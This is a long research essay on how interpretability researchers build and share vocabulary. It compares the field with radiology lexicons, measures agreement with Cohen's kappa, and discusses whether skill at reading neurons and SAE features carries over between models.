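A novice at an archaeological dig sees dirt in several shades of brown. An archaeologist scratches a line around a darker patch and calls it a post mould, the stain left by a rotted wooden post. The novice can now see an outline and knows to look for others in a row. *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) uses videotapes of archaeologists at work to study how members of a profession learn to see such things. It defines professional vision as "socially organized ways of seeing and understanding events" that serve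 the interests of a particular group.

Archaeologists also have to record the colour of dirt more precisely than "brown". They use a Munsell chart, a set of colour patches, each with a name and a grid reference. Each patch has a hole beside it, and they move a trowel of dirt from hole to hole until they find the best match. *Practices of Color Classification in Professional Discourse* (1999) explains that scientists can compare observations only if they classify them with a single coding scheme. Because the chart pairs each name with a sample, two students who disagree about a colour can hold the dirt up to the same patch.

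Goodwin's other case is the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King. The jury watched a video of the beating, and a police expert for the defence took them through it in detail, sorting the officers' actions into escalations and de-escalations of force and treating small movements of King's body as signs of aggression. The jury acquitted the officers of nearly every charge. Nobody can tell how much these categories contributed to the verdict, but a set of names can clearly organise what people see without describing it fairly.

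Goodwin studied a few cases closely and ran no experiment, so we can't tell from this work how much a new word helps people notice things. A name probably helps most when it comes with instructions on where to look, as in the chick-sexing sheet.

A word can be in circulation without being shared in any useful sense. Someone coins it, as the *Curve Detectors* team did with "combing". Other people may then start to use it. Only when different people apply it to the same cases, without consulting each other, does a field have a shared vocabulary in the full sense. (Even then they could all be wrong, as a group of readers might be who called every fur detector a "dog's head detector".)

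### Measuring whether people mean the same thing

Suppose two researchers each look at the same 100 neurons and decide which are polysemantic. Each picks 20, and 12 of their picks are the same. They agree on 84 neurons, counting the 72 that neither picked. But two people who each picked 20 neurons at random would still agree on about 68, because both would leave out most of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

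$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The researchers' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. By convention, people call agreement slight for a kappa up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and almost perfect above that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when features are rare. If each researcher had picked only two neurons out of 100, with one in common, they would have agreed on 98% of the neurons, but kappa would still be about 0.49. Many features are rare, so raw agreement percentages would make interpretability's vocabulary look far better than it is.

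### Forty years of radiology glossaries

Radiologists have long tried to fix the meanings of their words. The Fleischner Society, a group of specialists in chest imaging, has published four glossaries. The first was Tuddenham's *Glossary of terms for thoracic radiology* (1984), followed by one for CT scans, *Glossary of terms for CT of the lungs* (Austin, Müller and colleagues, 1996). Hansell, Bankier and colleagues (2008) combined and updated the two in *Fleischner Society*, because new words had come into use, others had become obsolete and some had changed their meaning.

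The latest edition came 16 years later. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same reasons for the revision, but it keeps almost the same number of terms. It includes fewer signs and uses as few names taken from people as possible. It also adds pictures for nearly every term, much as the Munsell chart has a patch for every colour.

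Some terms stayed in the glossary but changed definition, which a count of terms would miss. The glossary gave the width of an acinus, a small unit of lung tissue, as about 6 to 10 millimetres in 2008 and 4 to 8 millimetres in 2024. The 2008 edition discouraged radiologists from using "bleb" for a small pocket of air, because only an arbitrary size limit separated it from a "bulla". The 2024 entry defines a bleb mainly by its location and omits the warning.

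BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging, has a similar history. Its first version dates from 1993, and it was extended to ultrasound in 2003 (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, 2013). It is now in its sixth edition. The summary of changes in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) lists dozens of revisions since 2013, many of which merge or drop terms. "Dystrophic" and "popcorn-like" calcifications are now both called "coarse", partly because radiologists are giving up names taken from food. "Milk of calcium" has become "layering", which describes what the radiologist can see instead of what the deposit is made of.

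The fourth edition of BI-RADS described some masses as "lobular". The fifth removed the word because readers confused it with "microlobulated", a term for a mass's edge. The sixth brought it back as "lobulated", to avoid confusion with lobular cancer, and removed "microlobulated" from the mammography section. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, expect the revisions to make reports more consistent, but say that their effect on practice is not yet clear.

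So in these two lexicons, much of the work after the early years has gone into correcting old terms. Choosing names also involves a trade-off. *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* defends picturesque terms such as "crazy paving" and the "atoll sign" because people remember them easily. The committees have increasingly preferred plain descriptions, which are duller but which a reader is more likely to apply correctly the first time.

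### Does teaching the words improve agreement?

A shared lexicon doesn't guarantee agreement. *Breast imaging reporting and data system* reports a kappa of only 0.37 for agreement on the final BI-RADS assessment of mammograms. All five radiologists agreed on whether to investigate further or simply follow up for 47 of 86 lesions. When radiologists reread the same cases, they repeated their own decision 85% of the time, so part of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency.

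Agreement varies a lot from word to word. For ultrasound images of 94 lesions, *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* found kappas of 0.61 for a lesion's orientation, 0.66 for its shape and 0.69 for its boundary. Radiologists can see all three directly, but for a final assessment they have to combine them into a judgement of risk. If interpretability is similar, researchers will agree fairly soon on whether a neuron responds to digits, and much later, if at all, on whether a feature represents deception.

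There is some evidence that agreement has improved. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon*, which tested readers on a newer kind of mammogram, reports a kappa of 0.50 for architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue), compared with 0.28 in an earlier study. For one category of breast density, it reports 0.60, compared with an earlier 0.25. The researchers suggest that readers have become more used to BI-RADS and that the images have improved. The readers and cases also differed, so the comparison can't show whether agreement rose because of the vocabulary or the images.

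Training trials come closer to testing the words themselves. AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002) describes a 1999 course that Wendie Berg and colleagues gave to 27 radiologists, with 54 quiz cases that Berg had prepared. The radiologists became markedly better at classifying lesions and at recommending biopsies. The improvement in biopsy recommendations is more interesting because a pathologist can check whether a lesion was cancer, whereas someone who gets better at classifying lesions may only be learning to use words the way the teacher does.

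Pathologists had less success with a harder problem. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, 211 people judged whether 69 thyroid lesions were invading nearby tissue, choosing from five answers. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.20 to 0.25 after a training lecture and was 0.24 in a later round. When the researchers reduced the question to whether a tumour had definitely invaded a blood vessel, kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.42 and then slipped to 0.40. Yet the share of lesions on which everybody agreed fell from 8.7% before the lecture to 2.9% after it. The lecture may have helped the typical pair of readers agree while a few people diverged from the rest.

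Teaching standard terms therefore seems to help, but a lecture is a weak way to do it. Radiologists have had such terms, illustrated manuals and regular revisions for decades, yet their agreement on difficult judgements is still often moderate. Interpretability researchers have had some of their terms for only a few years.

### Ribbons, folds and Heaps' law

In 1981 Jane Richardson published hand-drawn diagrams of dozens of proteins. She drew helices as coiled ribbons and strands as flat arrows, so a reader could see the whole fold without following hundreds of atoms. She had already named one common arrangement of strands the Greek key, after the pattern on Greek pottery. A standard way of drawing folds made it much easier to see when two proteins had the same one.

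SCOP, a catalogue that classifies protein structures by shape and ancestry, listed about 600 folds among 13,000 structures in 2001, and about 1,200 among 38,000 in 2009. The vocabulary of folds then apparently levelled off. SCOP's successor, SCOPe, added fewer than 100 over the next 12 years, although the number of structures it covered nearly tripled.

To judge a count like this, it helps to know how vocabularies normally grow. In ordinary text, the number of different words V rises with the total number of words n roughly according to Heaps' law:

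$$V = K n^{b}$$

K and b are constants that depend on the text, and in English b is often around 0.5. If K is 30 and b is 0.5, a collection of one million words contains about 30,000 different words, and one of four million contains about 60,000. The vocabulary doubles simply because there is four times as much text.

The same formula can describe folds, with structures in place of running words. From 2001 to 2009, the number of structures rose by a factor of about 2.9 and the number of folds by a factor of 2, which gives a b of about 0.65. Over the following 12 years, b was below 0.1. New folds did become rarer among the structures added to the catalogue, but this does not necessarily mean that biologists had seen nearly every fold in nature. SCOPe added many structures by automatically matching them to ones it already contained, which is unlikely to turn up new folds, and crystallographers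 tend to study proteins that crystallise well. In 2024, researchers searching AlphaFold's predicted structures reported thousands of possible new folds.

A count of interpretability's terms would overstate its progress, mainly because a field's vocabulary grows as it publishes more text, a pattern known as Heaps' law. The field now publishes far more than it did in 2020, so the number of terms would have grown even if nobody understood networks any better. The count would also include words that nobody uses any more and rival names for the same thing. Rival names can last a long time. *Terminology of pleural artifacts in ultrasound*, a study of 25 years of writing on lung ultrasound, found that the use of every term it tracked except the "aurora sign" was rising, and that people were still using several terms for similar things.

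### The words that interpretability has coined

Interpretability's best-known terms spread quickly by radiology's standards.

| Term | Introduced | In use by another group by | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector | 2020 | 2024 | Narrow and fairly precise |
| Polysemantic | 2020 | 2022 | Common, but researchers disagree about how many neurons it fits |
| Superposition | 2020 | 2022 | Common, but researchers disagree about how much it explains |
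| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | 2022 | Common, with several meanings |
| Induction head | 2021 | 2022 | Common, with a standard test |
| Attribution graph | 2025 | 2025 | In use, but tied to one family of methods |

The third column gives the latest possible date of each term's first outside use, since someone may well have used the term earlier in a blog post or chat channel. These dates show adoption, which is much easier to reach than agreement.

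"Induction head" is probably the closest to a fully shared term. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the head attends to that "B" and makes the model more likely to write it. To test a head, a researcher feeds the model a random string of tokens twice. During the second pass, an induction head should attend mainly to the token that followed the current one in the first pass. Two researchers can still disagree about how strong the effect must be, but they can settle most cases by running the same few lines of code. The test works on any model with attention heads, so the term also matters for whether skill carries over to later models.

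No such test settles what counts as polysemantic. Two careful researchers could give the same neuron different labels if one looked at what makes it fire and the other at what it adds to the output. "Superposition" is harder still to apply because it refers to an explanation, which nobody can see in a single neuron the way a radiologist can see a lobulated mass.

### One word and two communities

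Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how "mechanistic", the field's most prominent word, came to have at least four meanings. In the strictest sense, mechanistic research explains a network's output through cause and effect among its internal parts. More loosely, the word covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use it for any work by a particular community, and others use it for interpretability research in general.

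Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers no longer trusted. The distinction made sense in image research, where saliency maps were then the dominant method. But when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the label separated it from other researchers who were often doing the same thing. They had been analysing neurons, attention patterns and internal representations in language models since about 2016, and already had a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP, and their own track at a major conference.

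The groups also read different things. Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at workshops by invitation. Many of its members had come to the subject because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers in the older community complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods. The boundary became hard to defend on technical grounds. In a 2022 guide, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper to which the guide credited it as mechanistic, although that paper had used the technique. (Other researchers had in fact applied it to neural networks two years earlier.)

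Many in the older community eventually adopted the word "mechanistic" because work that used it was attracting students, money and attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this gives a false impression of unity, since the groups still duplicate each other's research. They belong to the language-research side themselves and rely partly on social media posts, so others might tell the story differently. But their account shows that a word can spread partly because people gain from using it, which makes its spread poor evidence of agreement.

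They describe milder trouble with "feature", which can mean a concept that a sparse autoencoder has isolated or, more traditionally, any property that represents the data, whether a person designed it or a network learned it. People usually settle such differences by arguing in the same venues. Radiologists have committees for this purpose, and interpretability researchers could set one up for a dozen or so of their most important terms.

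### How to measure interpretability's vocabulary

Both growth and agreement would be fairly easy to measure. To measure growth, a researcher could take a random sample of equal length from each year's papers and posts since 2020 and list the technical terms. Equal samples would remove most of the effect of Heaps' law. The researcher would then merge rival names and count a term only if at least three groups with no authors in common had used it in the previous two years. Terms that had dropped out of use would come off the list, so the total could also fall.

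To measure agreement, ten readers from both communities could apply ten terms to the same 200 neurons, features and attention heads, working alone and with the same displays. Each term would get its own kappa. Half of the readers would first study an illustrated glossary with clear cases, borderline cases and common mistakes, to test whether it improves agreement. The set should include some hand-built units with known functions, because a glossary might lead readers to agree on the wrong answer.

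The exercise needs a reasonably large number of readers and units. In the earlier example, with two readers, 100 neurons and a kappa of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.22 either way, so a change from 0.5 to 0.6 would be too small to detect. More readers and more units would narrow the margin, and repeating the exercise every two years with fresh units would show how fast the vocabulary is growing.

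### New words for machine concepts

So far, people have named things they could see. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that these names won't be enough, because AI models divide up the world differently from people. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the experts, and may have rested on a general idea that no human player had. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters had no names either.

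Using an old word for a machine's concept can also lead to mistakes. In 2017 researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name makes it easy to assume that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new name, as a reminder that what it represents probably differs from the human idea in ways nobody has worked out.

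Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any concept without new words if they use enough ordinary language, but say this would be unworkable, like having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". They are right that a short word is more convenient, and it is also easier to combine with others. But someone still has to understand the concept before the word is useful, and they concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

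They also propose a way to make such words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word with its own embedding, put it into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust only the new embedding until the model gives the desired kind of answer. In one test, they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

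That word carried a human idea into the model. To go the other way, the researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". They noticed that a high-scoring recipe was effusive and a low-scoring response was a refusal. This is a start, but they did not test whether other people could learn what the word meant.

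Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the method on seven simple kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. On average, the new words moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, and tested each description by putting it in the request in place of the word and measuring its effect. The fuller descriptions moved the model 83% of the way on average, and the best single-word synonyms moved it 39%.

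Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response fell from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If sharing a word means applying it in the same way, the two models shared "lack" with each other but not with people.

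A word can control a model reliably while the person using it has no idea, or a wrong idea, of what it means. This is a serious objection to using learned words to understand models. Fuller descriptions can mislead too. The description for deliberately wrong answers called for random strings of characters and misspellings. It pushed the model 127% of the way to the target, further than the word itself did, but someone reading it would expect gibberish, whereas the training examples were simply incorrect.

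New words coined by humans can also cause problems for AI models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation on average. A research group that coins terms freely may therefore confuse the AI models it uses to describe features, at least until those models have seen the terms often enough.

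Researchers could use tools that radiologists already have to test learned words on people. One group would see 20 answers produced with a word and 20 produced without it, while another would read only the model's description of the word. Everyone would then sort 100 new answers independently. Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, would show whether they had learned the same meaning, and agreement with the true labels would show whether that meaning matched the model's. For "lack", readers who had seen the examples would probably do well because short answers are easy to recognise, while readers who had only the synonym would be guessing.

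## Whether skill learned on one model works on the next

A radiologist who learned to read chest X-rays in 1990 can still use that skill, because lungs have not changed. AI companies, however, replace their models within months. If each new model worked differently inside, skill learned on the old one could become useless before anyone had time to teach it.

This objection conflates three kinds of change. Developers may retrain a model, which gives the same design new weights. They may adopt a new design, with different parts or different connections between them. Or researchers may study the same model with a new instrument, as they did when they moved from neurons to SAE features. So far, new instruments have probably made more of researchers' skill obsolete than new models have.

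### The universality claim

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models, even models that learn different tasks. Researchers call this universality. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues thought, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

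Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models of different designs. The latter are neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two neurons can fire on mostly the same photographs without detecting the same feature, as a fur detector and a dog detector would.

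"Universal" can also mean several things, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Two models might give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual parts that do the same job. Matching parts would help a researcher who studies neurons most. But the researcher's skill could still carry over without them, since two networks with no matching neurons might still contain the same kinds of neuron.

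### New weights in the same design

Fine-tuning changes a model least. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired. This suggests that an auditor's knowledge of the original model would help in reading its fine-tuned versions, although the models they studied had planted behaviours, which may be easier to read than natural ones.

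Training again from scratch is a harder test. Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of the language model GPT-2 that had learned from the same data but started from different random weights. For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some would match fairly well by luck. So the researchers also searched among random mixtures of neurons, and scored each neuron by how much better its real matches were:

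$$\varrho = \text{average over the other copies of}\;\left(\rho_{\text{best neuron}} - \rho_{\text{best random mixture}}\right)$$

If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures 0.2, it scores the difference, 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. In the small version, about 4.2% did.

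A researcher who had memorised what each neuron does in one copy would therefore have to start almost from scratch on the next. But most of the universal neurons had clear meanings and fell into a few families. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that fired on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, to plurals, or to places in Japan.

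The general layout also recurred in all five copies. From about halfway through the network, neurons that make a group of related words more likely became steadily more common, until neurons that make such groups less likely outnumbered them near the end. Five models from another series, Pythia, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. Someone who had learned the families and the layout on one copy would know what to look for in the others.

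The low percentages may also understate how much skill carries over. Suppose one network has separate neurons for Canada and Japan, while another has a single neuron for foreign places. The country neurons might not match the foreign-places neuron closely enough to pass the test, but a competent researcher could interpret all three.

Universal neurons also seem to stabilize early. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five small GPT-2 models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and found these neurons highly stable, particularly in the deeper layers. If larger models behave the same way, people could start learning to read a new model before its training ends.

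### New designs

The best-known evidence that different designs converge comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave two models the same inputs and recorded each input's nearest neighbours, meaning the other inputs that a model represented most similarly to it. If the two models share four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, its overlap is 0.4. They averaged this overlap over many inputs.

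Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on the most tasks also had the most similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also represented captions more like the way vision models represented the matching pictures. The researchers suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have less room to differ.

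*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later narrowed the claim to local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie closest together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that when researchers correct for chance similarity, the overlap in nearest neighbours still grows with model size, but most of the growth in a broader measure disappears. Even the overlap collapses on larger sets of test inputs, perhaps partly because the test becomes stricter. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may show various other dogs, but among a million they could be ten almost identical pictures of one breed.

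A model's design also seems to matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares models in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens with models in which it can also draw on later ones. By one measure, this difference was a better predictor of how similar the models' middle layers were than the company or the training data, though a second measure was inconclusive.

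Even perfect convergence in this sense might not help someone who reads neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons, with activations of (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a car. Rotating both points by 45 degrees gives a second network, with activations of about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). The dog and the car are as far apart as before, so a measure based on distances would treat the two networks as identical. But the first network has one neuron for the dog and one for the car, while in the second both neurons respond to both. Huh and colleagues' results are therefore more encouraging for people who look for directions in the activations than for people who read single neurons.

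Much of what people learned on InceptionV1 didn't carry over to language models. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors have no use in a model that handles only text. The weights of such a model don't form small pictures either, because they don't correspond to positions in an image. Synthetic images have no easy equivalent in text, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps.

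Some ways of working did carry over. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 form a family that covers every orientation, and letter neurons in GPT-2 form one that covers most of the alphabet. A researcher who had learned on InceptionV1 to look for the rest of a family after finding one member could usefully have done the same in GPT-2. Within language models, induction heads recur across many designs, as do successor heads, which help continue sequences such as days of the week.

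Parts with the same name can also work differently in different models. An InceptionV1 neuron's activation is either zero or positive. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can also be negative, and strongly negative and strongly positive values may mean different things. Someone who learned on InceptionV1 to look only at the highest activations would miss the strongly negative ones.

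Researchers can also misread mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few separate groups of neurons, called "experts". Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that this is partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective.

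New designs can also make models easier to read. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, he found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is one researcher's judgement of his own model, but it is a reason not to assume that every new design makes old skill less useful.

### From neurons to features to graphs, and back

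The methods for reading models have changed about as fast as the models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued against using neurons as the unit of analysis because, although they are the natural unit of the computation, they are not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the small model the paper studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

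SAE features looked much clearer, and many researchers learned to read them. But the features depended partly on the SAE. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). In one large SAE, only about 30% of the features reappeared when they retrained it with different starting weights.

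The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) showed that a larger SAE finds features that a smaller one misses, and that many of the larger SAE's features break down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There seems to be no single correct list of features for an expert to learn, and knowledge of particular features may not carry over even to a second SAE on the same model.

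Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in March 2025 to give SAEs less priority, after finding that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful requests. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, according to Lindsey.

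Attribution graphs, a later tool, kept SAE-like features but required readers to follow the connections between hundreds of them. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) and the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described in *Circuits Updates* a version of the lens that gave better results and could replace the original. A reader has very little to learn after an upgrade like this, but going from a page of snippets to a graph means learning a new kind of display.

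By then, some researchers were already returning to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through SAE features. In October, Cammarata looked separately at the positive and negative ends of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that roughly 90% of these ends have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

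Cammarata thinks many neurons look muddled because they develop in steps that make sense only to someone who has seen the whole sequence. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also thinks that he and Olah misread the circuit that first led them to propose superposition. They saw a car feature spread into several dog neurons and thought it was hidden there for later neurons to recover, but he now says that no later neuron recovers it. If he is right, a 2019 mistake by two of the people most experienced at reading models influenced the field's choice of tools for years.

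Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons more directly. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the method also needs testing on unusual text, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers would most want the descriptions to be accurate in these cases.

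Researchers who return to neurons with the skill of 2020, reading a neuron from the text that activates it most, now have to learn to look at its outputs as well. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds both to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what makes it fire would probably call it polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name.

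### What an expert in SAE features keeps

An expert in SAE features who switches to neurons can no longer rely on the features they know or on their sense of how often a typical feature fires. But the displays are much the same. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the words the neurons promoted. These are also the main parts of a feature's page on Neuronpedia.

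Experience with misleading features should also help an expert on a new model. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, show a feature whose strongest activations all come from computer code, while its weaker ones come from many kinds of text. Someone who has been misled by such a feature has good reason to check a neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones.

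General skill probably carries over to a new model better than specific knowledge does, but nobody seems to have measured either. A simple test would be to have complete newcomers and people with a year's experience of SAE features interpret both SAE features and unfamiliar neurons. If the experienced group lost most of its lead on neurons, that would suggest they had mainly learned to work with SAEs.

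When tools change often, more skill is also lost between mentor and trainee, because mentors have to learn each new tool at the same time as their trainees. This problem may ease if old tools stay in use. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that researchers will use complementary tools for different parts of a model instead of settling on one. Less skill would then go to waste, but fewer people would be learning each tool.

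### Radiologists and new scanners

Radiologists had to adapt too when CT and then MRI were added to X-ray film. A chest film flattens the chest into one picture, with the ribs lying across the lungs, while a CT scan shows it in thin slices. Shades also mean different things in MRI. Bone is white on an X-ray because it absorbs the rays, but its hard outer layer looks dark on most MRI scans because it gives off little signal.

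Someone who learned from X-ray film where tumours grow and what they press on can still use that knowledge to read CT scans. Search methods seem to carry over less well, since CT readers who scrolled quickly through the stack of images found more nodules. The vocabulary was also slow to adapt, and X-rays and CT had separate glossaries for years.

Radiologists who moved from film to CT had a great advantage because both instruments showed the same body. They could compare the same nodule on each, and sometimes check it against a tissue sample. But when two SAEs divide a model's activations differently, there may be no fact about which one has found the real features. Researchers can still test what each reading predicts by changing the model and watching its output. The habit of checking readings this way should work with any instrument.

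### Are the models too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more basic objection in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that it may be impossible to compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study models from the top down, starting with patterns across the whole model. If they are right, researchers could become very good at reading small parts without coming close to understanding a whole model.

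A small share of a large model's neurons can still be too many for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% or so of the neuron activations in the chosen experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and the model's prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. When inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 models, it found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per neuron, a person working 40 hours a week would take about 20 weeks to look at the neurons needed for one token in the largest model.

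Quirke and colleagues found another sign that some of the complexity won't go away. They forced the features of SAE-like tools to be either on or off, so that a feature's exact strength could not carry unreadable information. The average feature became easier to interpret, but new features appeared that made no sense, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens. The researchers suspect that the unreadable information had moved into these new features.

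One reply is that people rarely need to understand a whole model at once. A biologist can use a protein structure without remembering where every atom is, and an attribution graph has to explain only one output. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that the danger may lie in a part nobody examined. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify a model as safe, but a much smaller one for an investigator looking for the cause of a known failure.

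Studying models from the top down wouldn't remove the need for skilled readers either. If researchers find a direction in the activations that seems to represent dishonesty, someone still has to judge whether it represents dishonesty or just the topic of lying. Complexity therefore limits how much of a model people can read, but it doesn't stop later researchers from reading that much better than earlier ones did. As models grow, the share people can read will shrink unless they get faster, so knowing where to look will matter more.

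## What happens to human skill when AI does the reading

Large models contain far more neurons and features than anyone could read, so researchers already use other AI models to do most of the reading, a practice called automated interpretation. As these models improve, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. But people may also keep doing a different part of the work, or learn from a model how to read better.

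### How an AI model labels a feature

One AI model, the explainer, receives some of the text snippets on which a feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. If the marked words include "freind", "adress" and "recieve", a good explainer will write something like "misspelled words". A second model, the scorer, receives only the description and predicts where the feature will fire in other passages. The better its predictions match the recorded activations, the higher the description scores.

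Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Their scorer predicted an activation for every token, and the score was essentially the correlation between predicted and real activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here a is the real activation on each token and s is the predicted one. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. A scorer that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 gets 0.97, but one that predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 gets −0.32.

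Scorers now often answer simpler questions, such as which passages make the feature fire at all, or whether someone has marked the right tokens in a passage. A description can be good enough for one question but not the other. For example, "legal documents" might be enough to pick out the right passages, but not the right tokens if the feature fires only on the word "plaintiff".

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The experts in their study took about 50 seconds to judge whether a feature's existing descriptions fitted its snippets. At that rate, one person working 40 hours a week would need nearly six weeks for the smallest of these SAEs and a year and nine months for the largest.

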